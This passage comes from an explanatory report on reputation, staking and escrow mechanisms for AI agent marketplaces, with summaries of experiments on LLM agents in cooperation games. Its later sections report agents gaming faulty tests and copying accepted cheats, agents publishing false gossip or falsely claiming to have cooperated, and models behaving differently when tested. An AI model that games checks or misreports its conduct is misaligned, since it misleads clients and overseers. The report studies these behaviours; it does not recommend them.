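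The reader still has the harder task of working out which clients are honest, which is not much easier than working out which agents are. A merchant in Fustat could ask an associate in Palermo whose judgment he trusted. A company could do something similar if its business partners published ratings from accounts it recognised, but a newcomer would not know which accounts to trust. The designers expected reputation systems for reviewers to fill this gap, but in May 2026 Xiong and colleagues found that none had yet emerged.

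Letting each reader choose her own reviewers also weakens deterrence. If every customer consults a different list, the travel company cannot predict how much business it will lose from a complaint. In Greif's model, a cheat needed a higher wage because every merchant expected the others to turn him away.

Xiong and colleagues would put more of the defence into the standard itself:

- Directories would apply one common test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
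- Each tag would have a fixed unit and range, and readers would know whether a high number is good or bad.
- The default summary would use a median, or an average without the extreme ratings, and would limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times.
- Feedback would have to refer to a payment or task that the program could check. Failing that, the summary would count supported and unsupported ratings separately.
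- Influence would cost more when more money was at stake, for example through a deposit.
- Reviewers with a common funder would share one limited vote, and nobody with the same funder as an agent's owner could rate that agent.

They have not tested these changes. The funding rule would work best against people who did not know about it, because those who did could fund their fake accounts from different sources. Requiring a payment looks harder to evade, but an operator can set up a fake customer, use it to pay itself and lose only the fee.

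### Payments as evidence

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to deal with self-payment by starting from the services a customer already uses. Instead of ratings, it uses 66 million x402 payments, worth only $6.1 million in total, that buyers made between March and August 2026.

Suppose a customer has paid $2 to a map service. Other users of the map service also pay a booking agent, which raises the agent's score with her. An attacker can create accounts that pay his own booking agent any amount, since the money comes back to him. But to connect those accounts with the customer, he must also have them pay the map service, and he does not get that money back. In the strictest version of the method, his agent's score cannot exceed either what the fake accounts have spent at services she uses or the $2 she has spent herself.

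The strict version gives many agents equal scores, so Ramji and colleagues also tested looser ones. The best of these put the service a buyer chose next at the top of the list for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when ranking services by number of customers. To manipulate the looser version, an attacker had to spend 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for an ordinary rule that recommends what similar customers buy. This protection holds only if the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already pays.

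*AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments between agents, relies on a similar limit. False accounts can declare any amount of trust in one another without increasing the trust that honest agents place in them as a group.

A payment is better evidence of a purchase than of satisfaction. The customer going to Lisbon paid for her ticket before she discovered the mistake. Repeated payments are better evidence of satisfaction, but only if customers notice bad work and can easily go elsewhere.

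### Ratings that lose weight with age

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service that keeps records on agents, software tools and data sources, and computes a score. An agent can look up a tool before using it and rate it afterwards. A small AI model can also write the rating automatically from the request and part of the result, so the records need not depend on users submitting ratings. That model could make the same mistake as the models in Advani's tests, which trusted an agent's confident closing message.

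Each rating has a score s between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless), and a weight w of at most 1. A rater gives full weight after using the agent and half weight after only inspecting it. Cairn keeps two totals for every agent, α for good evidence and β for bad, and both start at 1. When a new rating arrives, Cairn reduces the old evidence according to its age and then adds the new:

α ← 1 + (α − 1)e^(−λΔt) + ws

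β ← 1 + (β − 1)e^(−λΔt) + w(1 − s)

Δt is the time since the last update in days, and λ is ln 2 / 3, which halves the weight of old evidence every three days. When somebody looks up the agent, Cairn ages the totals to that moment and calculates:

- mean: μ = α / (α + β)
- amount of evidence: n = α + β − 2
- confidence: c = n / (n + 3)
- score: cμ + (1 − c) × ½

A new agent without ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero. Suppose its first rating is the worst possible, with full weight. Then α stays at 1 and β rises to 2, so the mean is 1/3 and the confidence is 1/4. The score falls only slightly, to 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.458, whereas ERC-8004's average would be zero.

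It takes several complaints to lower an agent's score substantially. Ten of the worst ratings at once would bring it down to 0.18, with a confidence of 0.77. Cairn also does not recommend agents whose confidence is below 0.3, so a single rating cannot get a new agent recommended.

The short memory suits a web service that breaks one week and works again the next, or an agent whose operator has just changed the model, but it is less suited to deterring dishonesty. After twelve days without new ratings, the ten complaints would together count for less than one fresh complaint, and the score would be back at 0.48. A trader in Palermo would have had little reason to fear complaints if he could clear his name by staying idle for twelve days.

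Cairn gives its raters written descriptions of what each score means, which might help with rating inflation. On platforms where people rate people, customers often give five stars for acceptable service because they know a lower rating could mean less work for a driver or freelancer. Scores then cluster near the top, making it hard to tell a mediocre driver from an excellent one.

Automatic ratings should be less exposed to that pressure, but the ERC-8004 records show similar crowding. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all averaged between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but they ranged from 40 to 100 on Base. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.05.

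A fair score helps only if customers can find it. Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search on 218 tools and data sources, using descriptions of tasks that agents had carried out. The tool the agent had used was among the first five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time for tools with mostly bad ratings, because reports of failure resemble task descriptions less closely than reports of success do. A customer searching for a booking agent might therefore never see the warning about Lisbon, and she would be wrong to take its absence as a good sign.

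Chard and colleagues also had an AI model judge comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' "karma", the site's measure of standing (r = 0.02). A second AI model agreed closely with the first, although the two could share blind spots. The result suggests that popularity is a poor substitute for quality. This may apply less to payments because, unlike upvotes, they cost money.

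### When low-rated agents get no work

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method in simulations, with slightly stronger shrinkage towards 0.5 than in the live service. In each round, an agent picked another agent for a job, saw whether the job succeeded and submitted a rating. Some agents always answered correctly and some always answered wrongly. Others gave false ratings, alone or in groups, or worked honestly for a while before they began to misbehave. When the raters were truthful, the scores of unreliable agents were within 0.017, on average, of their true success rates.

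The way agents chose their partners greatly affected how well the system detected liars. Chard and colleagues measured detection with F1, which is 1 if the system catches every liar and accuses nobody else, and close to 0 if it catches hardly any. F1 was 1.00 when partners were chosen at random and 0.94 when agents with higher scores were more likely to get the job. It fell to 0.07 when agents got no work if their score was below 0.5 or had too little evidence behind it.

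The strict rule fails because an agent without work gets no new ratings. After one or two failures, a liar's score drops below 0.5 and clients stop hiring it, so the evidence against it never becomes strong enough for the system to label it a liar. This may suit clients in the short run, since they care more about avoiding bad agents than about labelling them. But the old ratings lose their weight, and the score drifts back towards that of an untried agent. In the runs where good scores only improved an agent's chances of being hired, agents that had turned bad returned to the pool this way and failed another client before the system flagged them again.

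The same rule can also hurt an honest agent, which has no way to earn better ratings if its first customers rate it unfairly or if its operator has since repaired a fault. The honest agents in Harbord's shipwreck case faced this problem under permanent exclusion.

One solution is to keep giving low-rated agents a few jobs whose results are easy to check, such as a booking with free cancellation. This would keep the evidence up to date and the damage small. But somebody would have to pay for these trials, and each customer would rather leave that to the others, which is a reason for the registry or the marketplace to run them.

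### When most raters are dishonest

Some agents in the simulations made false accusations by giving every other agent the worst possible rating. When few agents did this, the system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents, but as their share approached half, it flagged nearly all the honest ones. Groups that praised their own members and condemned everyone else went undetected once they were no longer a minority.

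Cairn's formula limits the effect of one rating, but one person can submit any number of ratings by using more accounts. Ten false perfect ratings raise a new agent's score to 0.82, while ten complaints lower it to 0.18. On Base, where a feedback record cost about a quarter of a cent, an attacker could match 1,000 honest ratings for $2.70.

Xiong and colleagues flagged more than half of the reviewers on each of the three blockchains they studied for coordinated ratings, and on two of the blockchains the flagged accounts had written over 90% of the feedback. These registries therefore lacked an honest majority, and applying Cairn's formula to their records would have produced results based mostly on coordinated ratings.

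Chard and colleagues accept that Sybil identities remain a fundamental threat. Anyone can read Cairn's records, but a rater needs a key from the service to submit one. The key requirement protects the scores only if the service can tell when a hundred applicants are really one company.

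## When does the loss of a reputation deter cheating?

The company behind a hundred false reviewers can also register its booking agent under a new name, with a clean record, if customers complain too often. Economists call this whitewashing. In Greif's model, the wage needed to keep agents honest nearly doubled if a cheat had even a one-in-ten chance each season of finding work again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that whitewashing also harms honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

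### Why newcomers pay dues

In each round of their game, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns a point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns two points and the other player loses one. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can look up how each name has behaved. After every round, some players leave and newcomers take their places.

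Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent. A player who cheats gains one point, but loses two when his next partner cheats him as punishment. If players can change names freely, he can come back as a newcomer and escape the punishment. The players could threaten to all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, which would make a new name useless. But then one malicious player, or one who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

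Friedman and Resnick found a sturdier arrangement, in which established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who must accept this to gain standing. A player who has been through this has a reason to keep his name. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the group earns about 5% less than it would if everyone cooperated. More generally, if a share r of the players leaves each round and r is below 30%, the group loses a fraction r / (2 − r) of what it would earn with full cooperation. They proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes.

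In practice, newcomers often face milder dues. When people traded cards for the game Magic online in the 1990s, the trader without a reputation had to send his card first. Suspicion can also do harm. After an online support group for parents of premature babies discovered an impostor, it began checking that members were such parents, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

### What a good record was worth on eBay

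Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much less buyers would pay a new seller than an established one. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had good ratings from more than 2,000 buyers. He prepared pairs of similar lots, and a random draw decided which lot in each pair he sold under his own name and which under one of seven new names. He gave all the buyers the same service.

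Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when Swanson sold under his established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 sale. He sold 63% of the lots he listed under that name and 56% of those he listed under the new ones, although chance could explain that difference. His public ratings may not account for the whole premium, because past customers were more common among the bidders on lots under his own name.

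Resnick and colleagues had no data on what a seller could have gained by cheating, so they could not say whether the premium was enough to deter it. A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends on how quickly buyers complain. A dealer who sells 30 lots a week at $15 earns about $36 a week from the premium. Only about half of eBay's buyers left ratings, so he would need at least 133 weeks to collect 2,000 ratings again under a new name. If the premium returned only then, abandoning his old name would cost him about $4,800 in lower prices. Taking payments for one week without sending anything would bring in only $450, but if complaints took eleven weeks to appear, he could take $4,950, which is more than he would lose.

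In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings. This had no measurable effect on sales or prices, though the test covered only 35 pairs. At the time, eBay showed buyers the number of good ratings minus the number of bad ones. The researchers suspect that few buyers clicked through to the details, in which case the complaints would have done little to deter cheating. They cite Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003.

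### Entry fees and permanent names

A marketplace could replace the dues with a fee for each new name. If it shared the money among its members, the fee would cost honest members nothing on average, while a cheat would pay again each time he returned. But people who stayed only briefly would not get their money back.

A single fee also cannot suit both rich and poor players. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a dollar is worth one point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a rich one. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a lifetime of cooperation is worth ten points. A fee would have to be about $111 to stop a rich player from cheating and coming back, but a poor player would pay at most $10 to take part. A marketplace that lists the agents of both large companies and students would have a similar problem.

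Friedman and Resnick preferred a system in which people could not replace their names. An intermediary would check each person's identity and certify one pseudonym per person for each community. A blind signature, a cryptographic method, would let the intermediary certify a pseudonym without learning which one it was, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members would distrust anyone without a certified pseudonym, so honest people would choose to get one, and others could then trust them from the start.

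With AI agents, the applicant is often a company, so the certificate would have to depend on who owns the company. Otherwise an owner could get a second name through a second company.

### Honest work or a single theft

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player who cheats a cooperative partner gains one point, however good the cheater's reputation is. An AI agent with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating, but it is also likely to handle more money, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, models both effects. The "agent" in that paper is whoever keeps the proceeds, which in practice probably means the operator. Whether an AI model itself responds to the loss of a reputation is a separate question.

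The model describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine v(F, M), the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent. The simulations use v = √(F × M). An agent with a level of 0.81 would get 18% of the maximum business at a maturity of 0.04 and 72% at a maturity of 0.64.

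Each period, the operator chooses between honest work and theft. An honest operator collects a fee and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves later ratings. A dishonest one takes part of the clients' money, forfeits any stake and starts again with a poor record. In the example below, each period is a month and business is capped at $10,000 a month.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
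| v(1,1) | Monthly business with the best possible record | 1 ($10,000) |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of the business | 0.05 |
| θ | Share of the business that the operator can steal | 0.5 |
| κ^R | Fixed cost of starting again | 0.1 ($1,000) |
| κ^S | Stake, as a share of the business | To be found |
| a | Monthly cost of tying up one dollar of stake | 0.02 |
| β | Value today of a dollar next month | Varies |

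### The stake needed for one month

The simplest calculation ignores the cost of quality and everything that happens after this month. Honest work then earns:

(f − aκ^S)v

Theft earns:

(θ − κ^S)v − κ^R

Theft is at least as profitable if:

[θ − f − (1 − a)κ^S]v ≥ κ^R

As long as the bracket is positive, the left side grows with v, so the agent with the best record is the hardest to deter. The two options are equally profitable for that agent when the stake is:

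κ^S = [θ − f − κ^R/v(1,1)] / (1 − a)

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.35 / 0.98, or about 36% of the value handled. An operator who steals $5,000 forfeits a stake of $3,571 and spends $1,000 to start again, which leaves $429. An honest operator earns $500 and pays $71 to tie up the stake, which also leaves $429. An agent that handles only $2,000 a month needs no stake, because the $1,000 its operator could steal would only just cover the cost of restarting.

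The formula assumes that every theft costs the operator the stake. If only half did, the required stake would be about 73% of the value handled. Spending on quality also makes honesty less profitable, and at $200 a month it would raise the required stake from 36% to about 38%.

### How future income changes the result

A thief also gives up future fees, which can matter much more than the cost of quality. The model has an exact solution for the limiting case where records don't change from month to month, so an honest agent keeps its present business indefinitely. In the example, an agent that starts again gets 1% of the maximum business, as in the paper's simulations, and never grows.

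With no stake and a β of 0.95, the fees of the agent with the best record are worth $10,000 today. Theft is worth about $4,100, so reputation alone keeps the operator honest. With a β of 0.85, the fees are worth $3,333 and theft about $4,030, so reputation alone is not enough. An operator who expected a rival to take his customers within about seven months might well discount the future that heavily.

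A better record raises the value of honesty and the amount that can be stolen at the same time. Without a stake, the second effect is stronger in this limiting case if:

θ > f / (1 − β)

The left side is what the operator can steal now from each dollar of monthly business, and the right side is the value today of all the fees from that dollar. With a β of 0.85, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.33, so the temptation to steal grows with the business. The operator stays honest while the agent handles less than about $5,830 a month and steals once it handles more. Clients who picked the agent with the best record would then get the one whose operator has the most reason to steal from them. A stake of about 8% of the business would prevent the theft, compared with the 36% needed when future income is ignored.

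These figures assume that the thief never rebuilds his business. With a β of 0.95, an operator who could rebuild and steal again every nine months would do better than an honest one, even if he earned nothing in between. If rebuilding took ten months, he would do slightly worse. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to rebuild a record, and false ratings, which Xiong and colleagues found to be cheap, can shorten that time.

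### The simulations

When records change faster, the model has no simple formula, so *Tempting the Agent* solves it numerically for many combinations of level and maturity. Raising the stake or giving the future more weight generally reduced the number of combinations in which theft was the best choice. In one set of runs, where records changed very slowly and β was 0.9, theft was the best choice for agents with good records if there was no stake. Raising the stake in steps to 30% removed every case in which theft was the best choice. As records changed faster, the exact solution became less accurate, and temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation.

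A larger stake can also make theft more tempting for a successful agent whose operator is very patient. With a β of 0.99, tying up a $3,571 stake indefinitely at $71 a month costs about $7,100 in today's money, twice what a thief would forfeit. Raising the stake then reduces the value of honest work more than the value of theft. In the limiting case, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as tying it up costs less than the fee. Operators this patient already have a strong reason to protect their future income.

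The simulations also compared thieves who had to start again under a new name with thieves who kept the old one. Theft was generally profitable in fewer cases when they had to start again, even though whitewashing is supposed to be an escape. This is because the old record survives a theft largely intact in the model. If each month's ratings make up a tenth of the score, even a total theft only lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.81. An agent with a mature record would lose about 5% of its business.

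A real operator would use whichever name, old or new, brought him more business. A registry should therefore make a proven theft count for far more than one bad month. But if he can easily get a new name, the registry cannot leave him worse off than a newcomer, so how well it treats newcomers limits how severe any punishment can be.

### What the remedies cost honest agents

In the example, the 36% stake costs an honest operator about 14% of his fee and may also reduce the quality of his work. *Tempting the Agent* proves that, for an agent that always stays honest, a larger stake never increases the best level of effort and can lower it, because extra business becomes less profitable. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents theft. Paying interest on the deposit would reduce the burden. Somebody must also decide when an operator has forfeited the deposit, and Friedman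 and Resnick saw this need for a central authority as a disadvantage of deposits compared with entry fees.

Letting trust grow slowly requires no deposit, but it limits honest newcomers to small jobs. With the formula in the simulations, a new agent's maturity takes about 23 periods to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 if the latest period counts for a tenth of the total, and about 225 periods if it counts for a hundredth. Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers on small jobs was less efficient than making them pay dues. Dues at least benefit the established players, whereas keeping a job small reduces what both sides earn.

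In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the work is done. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in February 2026, lets a client deposit the money for a task and an evaluator decide whether to release or refund it. An honest agent has to wait for its fee, and somebody has to pay for the evaluation, but escrow reduces what an operator can steal. If it lowered that sum in the example from $5,000 to $3,000, the stake needed in the one-month calculation would fall from 36% to about 15%. Escrow cannot protect all of the client's money, because a booking agent needs some of it to buy the ticket. And an evaluator who saw only a booking confirmation would have released the fee for the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon.

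A marketplace can also limit how much clients risk at any one time. *AgentValve*, a design published in October 2026, does this with a network of trust measured in money. When a client is satisfied with a $10 job, its trust in that agent grows by $10. A client can pay an unfamiliar agent only if chains of such trust connect them and have enough unused capacity. The payment ties up that capacity until the client rates the job. A good or neutral rating frees it, and a bad one removes it permanently.

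If two honest clients each trust a cheat with up to $10, honest clients can have at most $20 at risk with him and his false identities, because every chain of trust leading to them passes through one of these two links. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at its limit, while under rules based on everyone's ratings it grew in proportion to the number of identities. A new agent pays a non-refundable fee equal to the amount it is first trusted with, so an operator who pays $50 to enter and then steals $50 gains nothing.

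The main drawback of this protection for honest agents is lost business. One test used a network of 1,055 participants, built from Ethereum transactions, and 100 payments of about $12 or less. Between 13% and 50% of the payments succeeded, depending on the limits on how many chains a payment could use and how long those chains could be. Even without these limits, 44% would have failed because the network contained too little trust. In a denser simulated network of 8,192 participants, every payment succeeded under the loosest limits.

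The system also charges between $0.04 and $0.21 to process a common payment. That is a trivial addition to the price of a flight, but the 66 million agent payments that Ramji and colleagues studied averaged only about nine cents. Malicious clients can also do damage by giving honest agents bad ratings. If chains can have up to ten links, each dollar these clients pay to honest agents can destroy up to nine dollars of trust between honest participants.

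The limit applies only to the money at risk at one moment, so a patient cheat can steal more than that over time. If a client gives no rating before the deadline, the system treats the job as neutral and frees the capacity it used. A customer who discovered only at the airport that her ticket was non-refundable would probably be too late to rate the job, and the agent could use the same capacity to sell the next customer the wrong ticket. A longer deadline would catch more of these cases but tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

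## Do AI agents change their conduct when their reputation is at stake?

Suppose the customer with the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon publishes a complaint and other customers read it. This could change how booking agents behave in three ways.

The model could take its record into account while it works. If the agent's instructions or memory include the fact that customers publish ratings, the model might check the fare again before it pays. This would work immediately, and the loss it avoids would fall mainly on the travel company. But the model itself stays the same, so the effect may last only as long as that information remains there.

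Customers could stop using the agent, which would lose the travel company fees, or the travel company could replace the model behind it, which would lose the developer fees. Customers can leave before their next trip, but only after somebody has noticed the wrong fare and reported it. This kind of selection works even if the agent doesn't act to protect its record.

The developer could also retrain the model to read fare rules correctly, though the developer would pay for the training and might lose sales in the meantime. This is probably the slowest remedy, since everyone has to wait for a new version, but it can improve every agent built on the model.

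### Why gossip can make cooperation pay

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models take a public record into account. In their donation game, nine AI agents meet in pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, can give up 1 point so that the other receives 5. The players then switch roles and meet new partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient cannot repay its donor. In the version with gossip, called ALIGN, the recipient publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

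Let c be the cost of giving, b the benefit to the recipient, and γ the value today of a point next round. Suppose everyone gives to players with a clean record and never gives to anyone who has refused. A donor who gives pays c now, receives b next round, pays c again in the round after that, and so on:

−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor who refuses keeps c but never receives anything again, so refusing is worth 0. Giving is worth at least as much when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. If the donor gives up 1 point (c) and the recipient gains 5 (b), γ must be at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues used a γ of 0.99 in their main tests, which makes giving worth about 198 points.

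Without gossip, no future partner hears of a refusal, so a self-interested donor refuses. A known last round has the same effect. In that round, a refusal can't hurt the donor later, so it keeps its point. Everyone can foresee this, so donors in the round before gain nothing from a clean record and refuse too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An operator who plans to close its service on a fixed date is in a similar position.

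Even with gossip and no known end to the interactions, everyone refusing to cooperate is also an equilibrium, just as Greif's merchants could all ignore an agent's past. In theory, then, gossip can support cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

### What the eight models did

The table shows how often donors gave. Every game lasted 36 rounds, but the agents knew this only in the last column.

| Model | Type | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round |
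|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |

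The four models that Zhu and colleagues classed as reasoning models behaved much as the theory predicts for self-interested players. They gave nothing without gossip, gave most of the time with it, and almost stopped when they knew which round was the last. DeepSeek's reasoning model also stopped giving when γ was lowered to 0.1, where giving is no longer in a player's interest, but gave 80% of the time when γ was 0.5.

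GPT-4o Mini gave 96% of the time even with a known last round, and every time when γ was 0.1. A client might prefer an agent this generous, but its generosity isn't evidence that reputation restrains it. The difference between the two types of model is also inconsistent. DeepSeek's chat model matched the reasoning models in all three columns, and Kimi-K2 still gave about half the time when γ was 0.1.

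In another test, closer to the work of a booking agent, six sellers chose between high quality and cheaper low quality, and buyers published reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With Kimi-K2, the share rose from 26% to 99%, but buyers ordered the more expensive customised product only 38% of the time, and the sellers earned less than they had without reviews. GPT-4o Mini had been generous in the donation game, but here it supplied high quality only 13% of the time even with reviews.

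### False gossip

Some agents published false gossip without being instructed to. One running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused, and one running on Qwen3 condemned a donor that had given.

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that never gave anything, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the other players still scored higher on average than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. This defence suits a small group with only two liars. It is less suited to the ERC-8004 registries, where Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers as probably coordinated and a new customer has no experience to compare with the ratings.

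When donors could also report on themselves, giving fell from 94% to 15% with LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi-K2, and from 69% to zero with Qwen3. DeepSeek's reasoning model always gave and always told the truth. In one first round, an agent running on Qwen3 refused to give but announced that it had given. It reasoned that others might not know which report to believe, because nobody had a track record. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models. That is fair for five of the eight, but the results for the other three are a reason for caution about registries that let operators answer their critics.

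Replacing the written messages with a 1 or a 0 also reduced cooperation sharply, unless the agents knew which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than they did with messages. A bare number in a registry may therefore influence agents less than a short explanation would.

### Instructions and newer models

The prompts described these agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and instructed them to care only about their own payoffs. In the games with gossip, the prompts also reminded donors that the recipient's message would be permanent and visible to everyone. A booking agent with instructions only about flights and budgets may never consider its ratings. An operator could add a reminder about ratings, but these experiments don't show how a model would respond when the reward goes to the operator rather than the model.

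Several of the models are also old for late 2026. GPT-4o Mini came out in 2024 and o4-mini in spring 2025.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation in four games. It used some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and also told each one to maximise its own points. Its scale runs from 0%, where everyone cheats, to 100%, where everyone cooperates.

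| What the players had | Average result |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the game itself | 7% |
| A record of each new partner's last three rounds | 32% |
| The same record, plus the histories of that partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator who could play for them | 70% |
| Binding contracts for payments between players | 80% |

Reputation helped, but much less than in ALIGN. The models refused 80–100% of the time to cooperate with partners who had just cheated. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. An agent has little reason to build a good record if others then treat it worse than a newcomer.

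The newer models may explain the difference from ALIGN, but the experiments also differed in other ways that could explain it. Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models in one group, whereas the players in each ALIGN game seem to have shared a model, which would make it easier for them to predict one another. They also showed players a list of past actions instead of written judgments. Whatever the reason, ALIGN's high cooperation rates are a poor guide to what a registry would achieve among agents from competing companies.

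### When agents can choose their partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let 20 agents form opinions of one another, gossip and, unlike ALIGN's players, decide whom to deal with again. All ran on GPT-4o mini, and some had instructions to put the group's welfare first. One game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Cooperation in this game reached 93% with the whole system and only 9% without it.

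Removing gossip lowered cooperation only from 93% to 90%, while removing the agents' opinions of one another lowered it to 46%. The agents seem to have relied mainly on their own experience, which is closer to bilateral reputation than to a shared system. That can work when 20 agents meet repeatedly, but it would not help someone who books a trip once a year. In another game, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so the agents had little bad news to pass on.

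In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) added a public score to a market where agents could already talk and remember their partners. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 produced goods and bartered for the ones they needed. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 programs that always cheated.

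Honest agents earned an average of 1,105 points with the public score and 1,209 without it. The gap could be chance, because each condition had only one run and the score group was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of these programs arrived. The score was also a weak punishment, because everyone started with a perfect 1.0 and each trade counted for a tenth of the new score. An agent that cheated on its first trade still had 0.9.

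When agents could both see scores and cut ties with cheats, honest agents earned 1,352 points. The best result, 1,556 points, came from using a mediator. If both agents delegated a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat, regardless of their past records.

These studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues compared gossip with silence, and gossip made a large difference because it was the first public information about strangers. Ren and colleagues added opinions, gossip and partner choice together, and the opinions mattered most. The agents in Ng and Shen's market could already warn one another, so a score could add less. This suggests that a registry will achieve little by publishing another score unless clients can use it to refuse business.

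### Retraining the model

A developer can use complaints to correct a model without teaching it about reputation or giving it any information about its ratings. For example, if many customers report that a model misreads fare rules, the developer can train it on fare rules.

Training a model to protect its own reputation is harder. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that the reward for good conduct is indirect. An action first affects what the recipient reports, then what others think of the agent, and only later how they treat it. Standard training methods had trouble connecting the reward with the action that earned it. In a donation game, these methods produced programs that treated every partner alike, whatever its record.

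Lin and colleagues instead had the learner estimate how other players respond to reputations and use those estimates to trace the effects of each action. The learner reached 99% of the score for full cooperation. However, the other players followed fixed rules, whereas players in a real market would also change their behavior. A developer would also have to apply the method to a large language model.

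### Copying a cheat from the record

In the studies of reputation, agents used a bad record to decide whom to trust, but they can also learn from a record how to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written only to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6-luna.

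When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, labeled by whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

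Vaid's agents had no reputation of their own to protect, since nobody told them that they would lose later work if they cheated, so the results are not evidence that reputation fails to deter cheating. They do suggest that a registry should be careful about what it publishes. If a complaint includes the exact trick, every agent that reads the file could learn it, whereas agents would probably learn less from a description of the harm. Vaid proposes testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading.

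The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. A complaint about an agent may also have more effect before the agent's work has received good ratings.

Telling agents how their work will be judged can prompt them to cheat. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence, but those agents worked in teams. A reminder about ratings could also encourage cheating if the rater can't tell good work from work that merely looks good. Recipients in the donation game always knew whether they had received their points, but the Lisbon customer at first saw only a booking confirmation.

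Models responded very differently to seeing an accepted cheat. One such example raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

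The habit mostly stayed within one conversation. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A good habit that an agent picks up during one job might also be mostly lost when the conversation ends.

### Work that nobody rates

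A good record helps a client only if the agent works as well for that client as it did on the jobs in the record. Developers have a similar problem with safety tests, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

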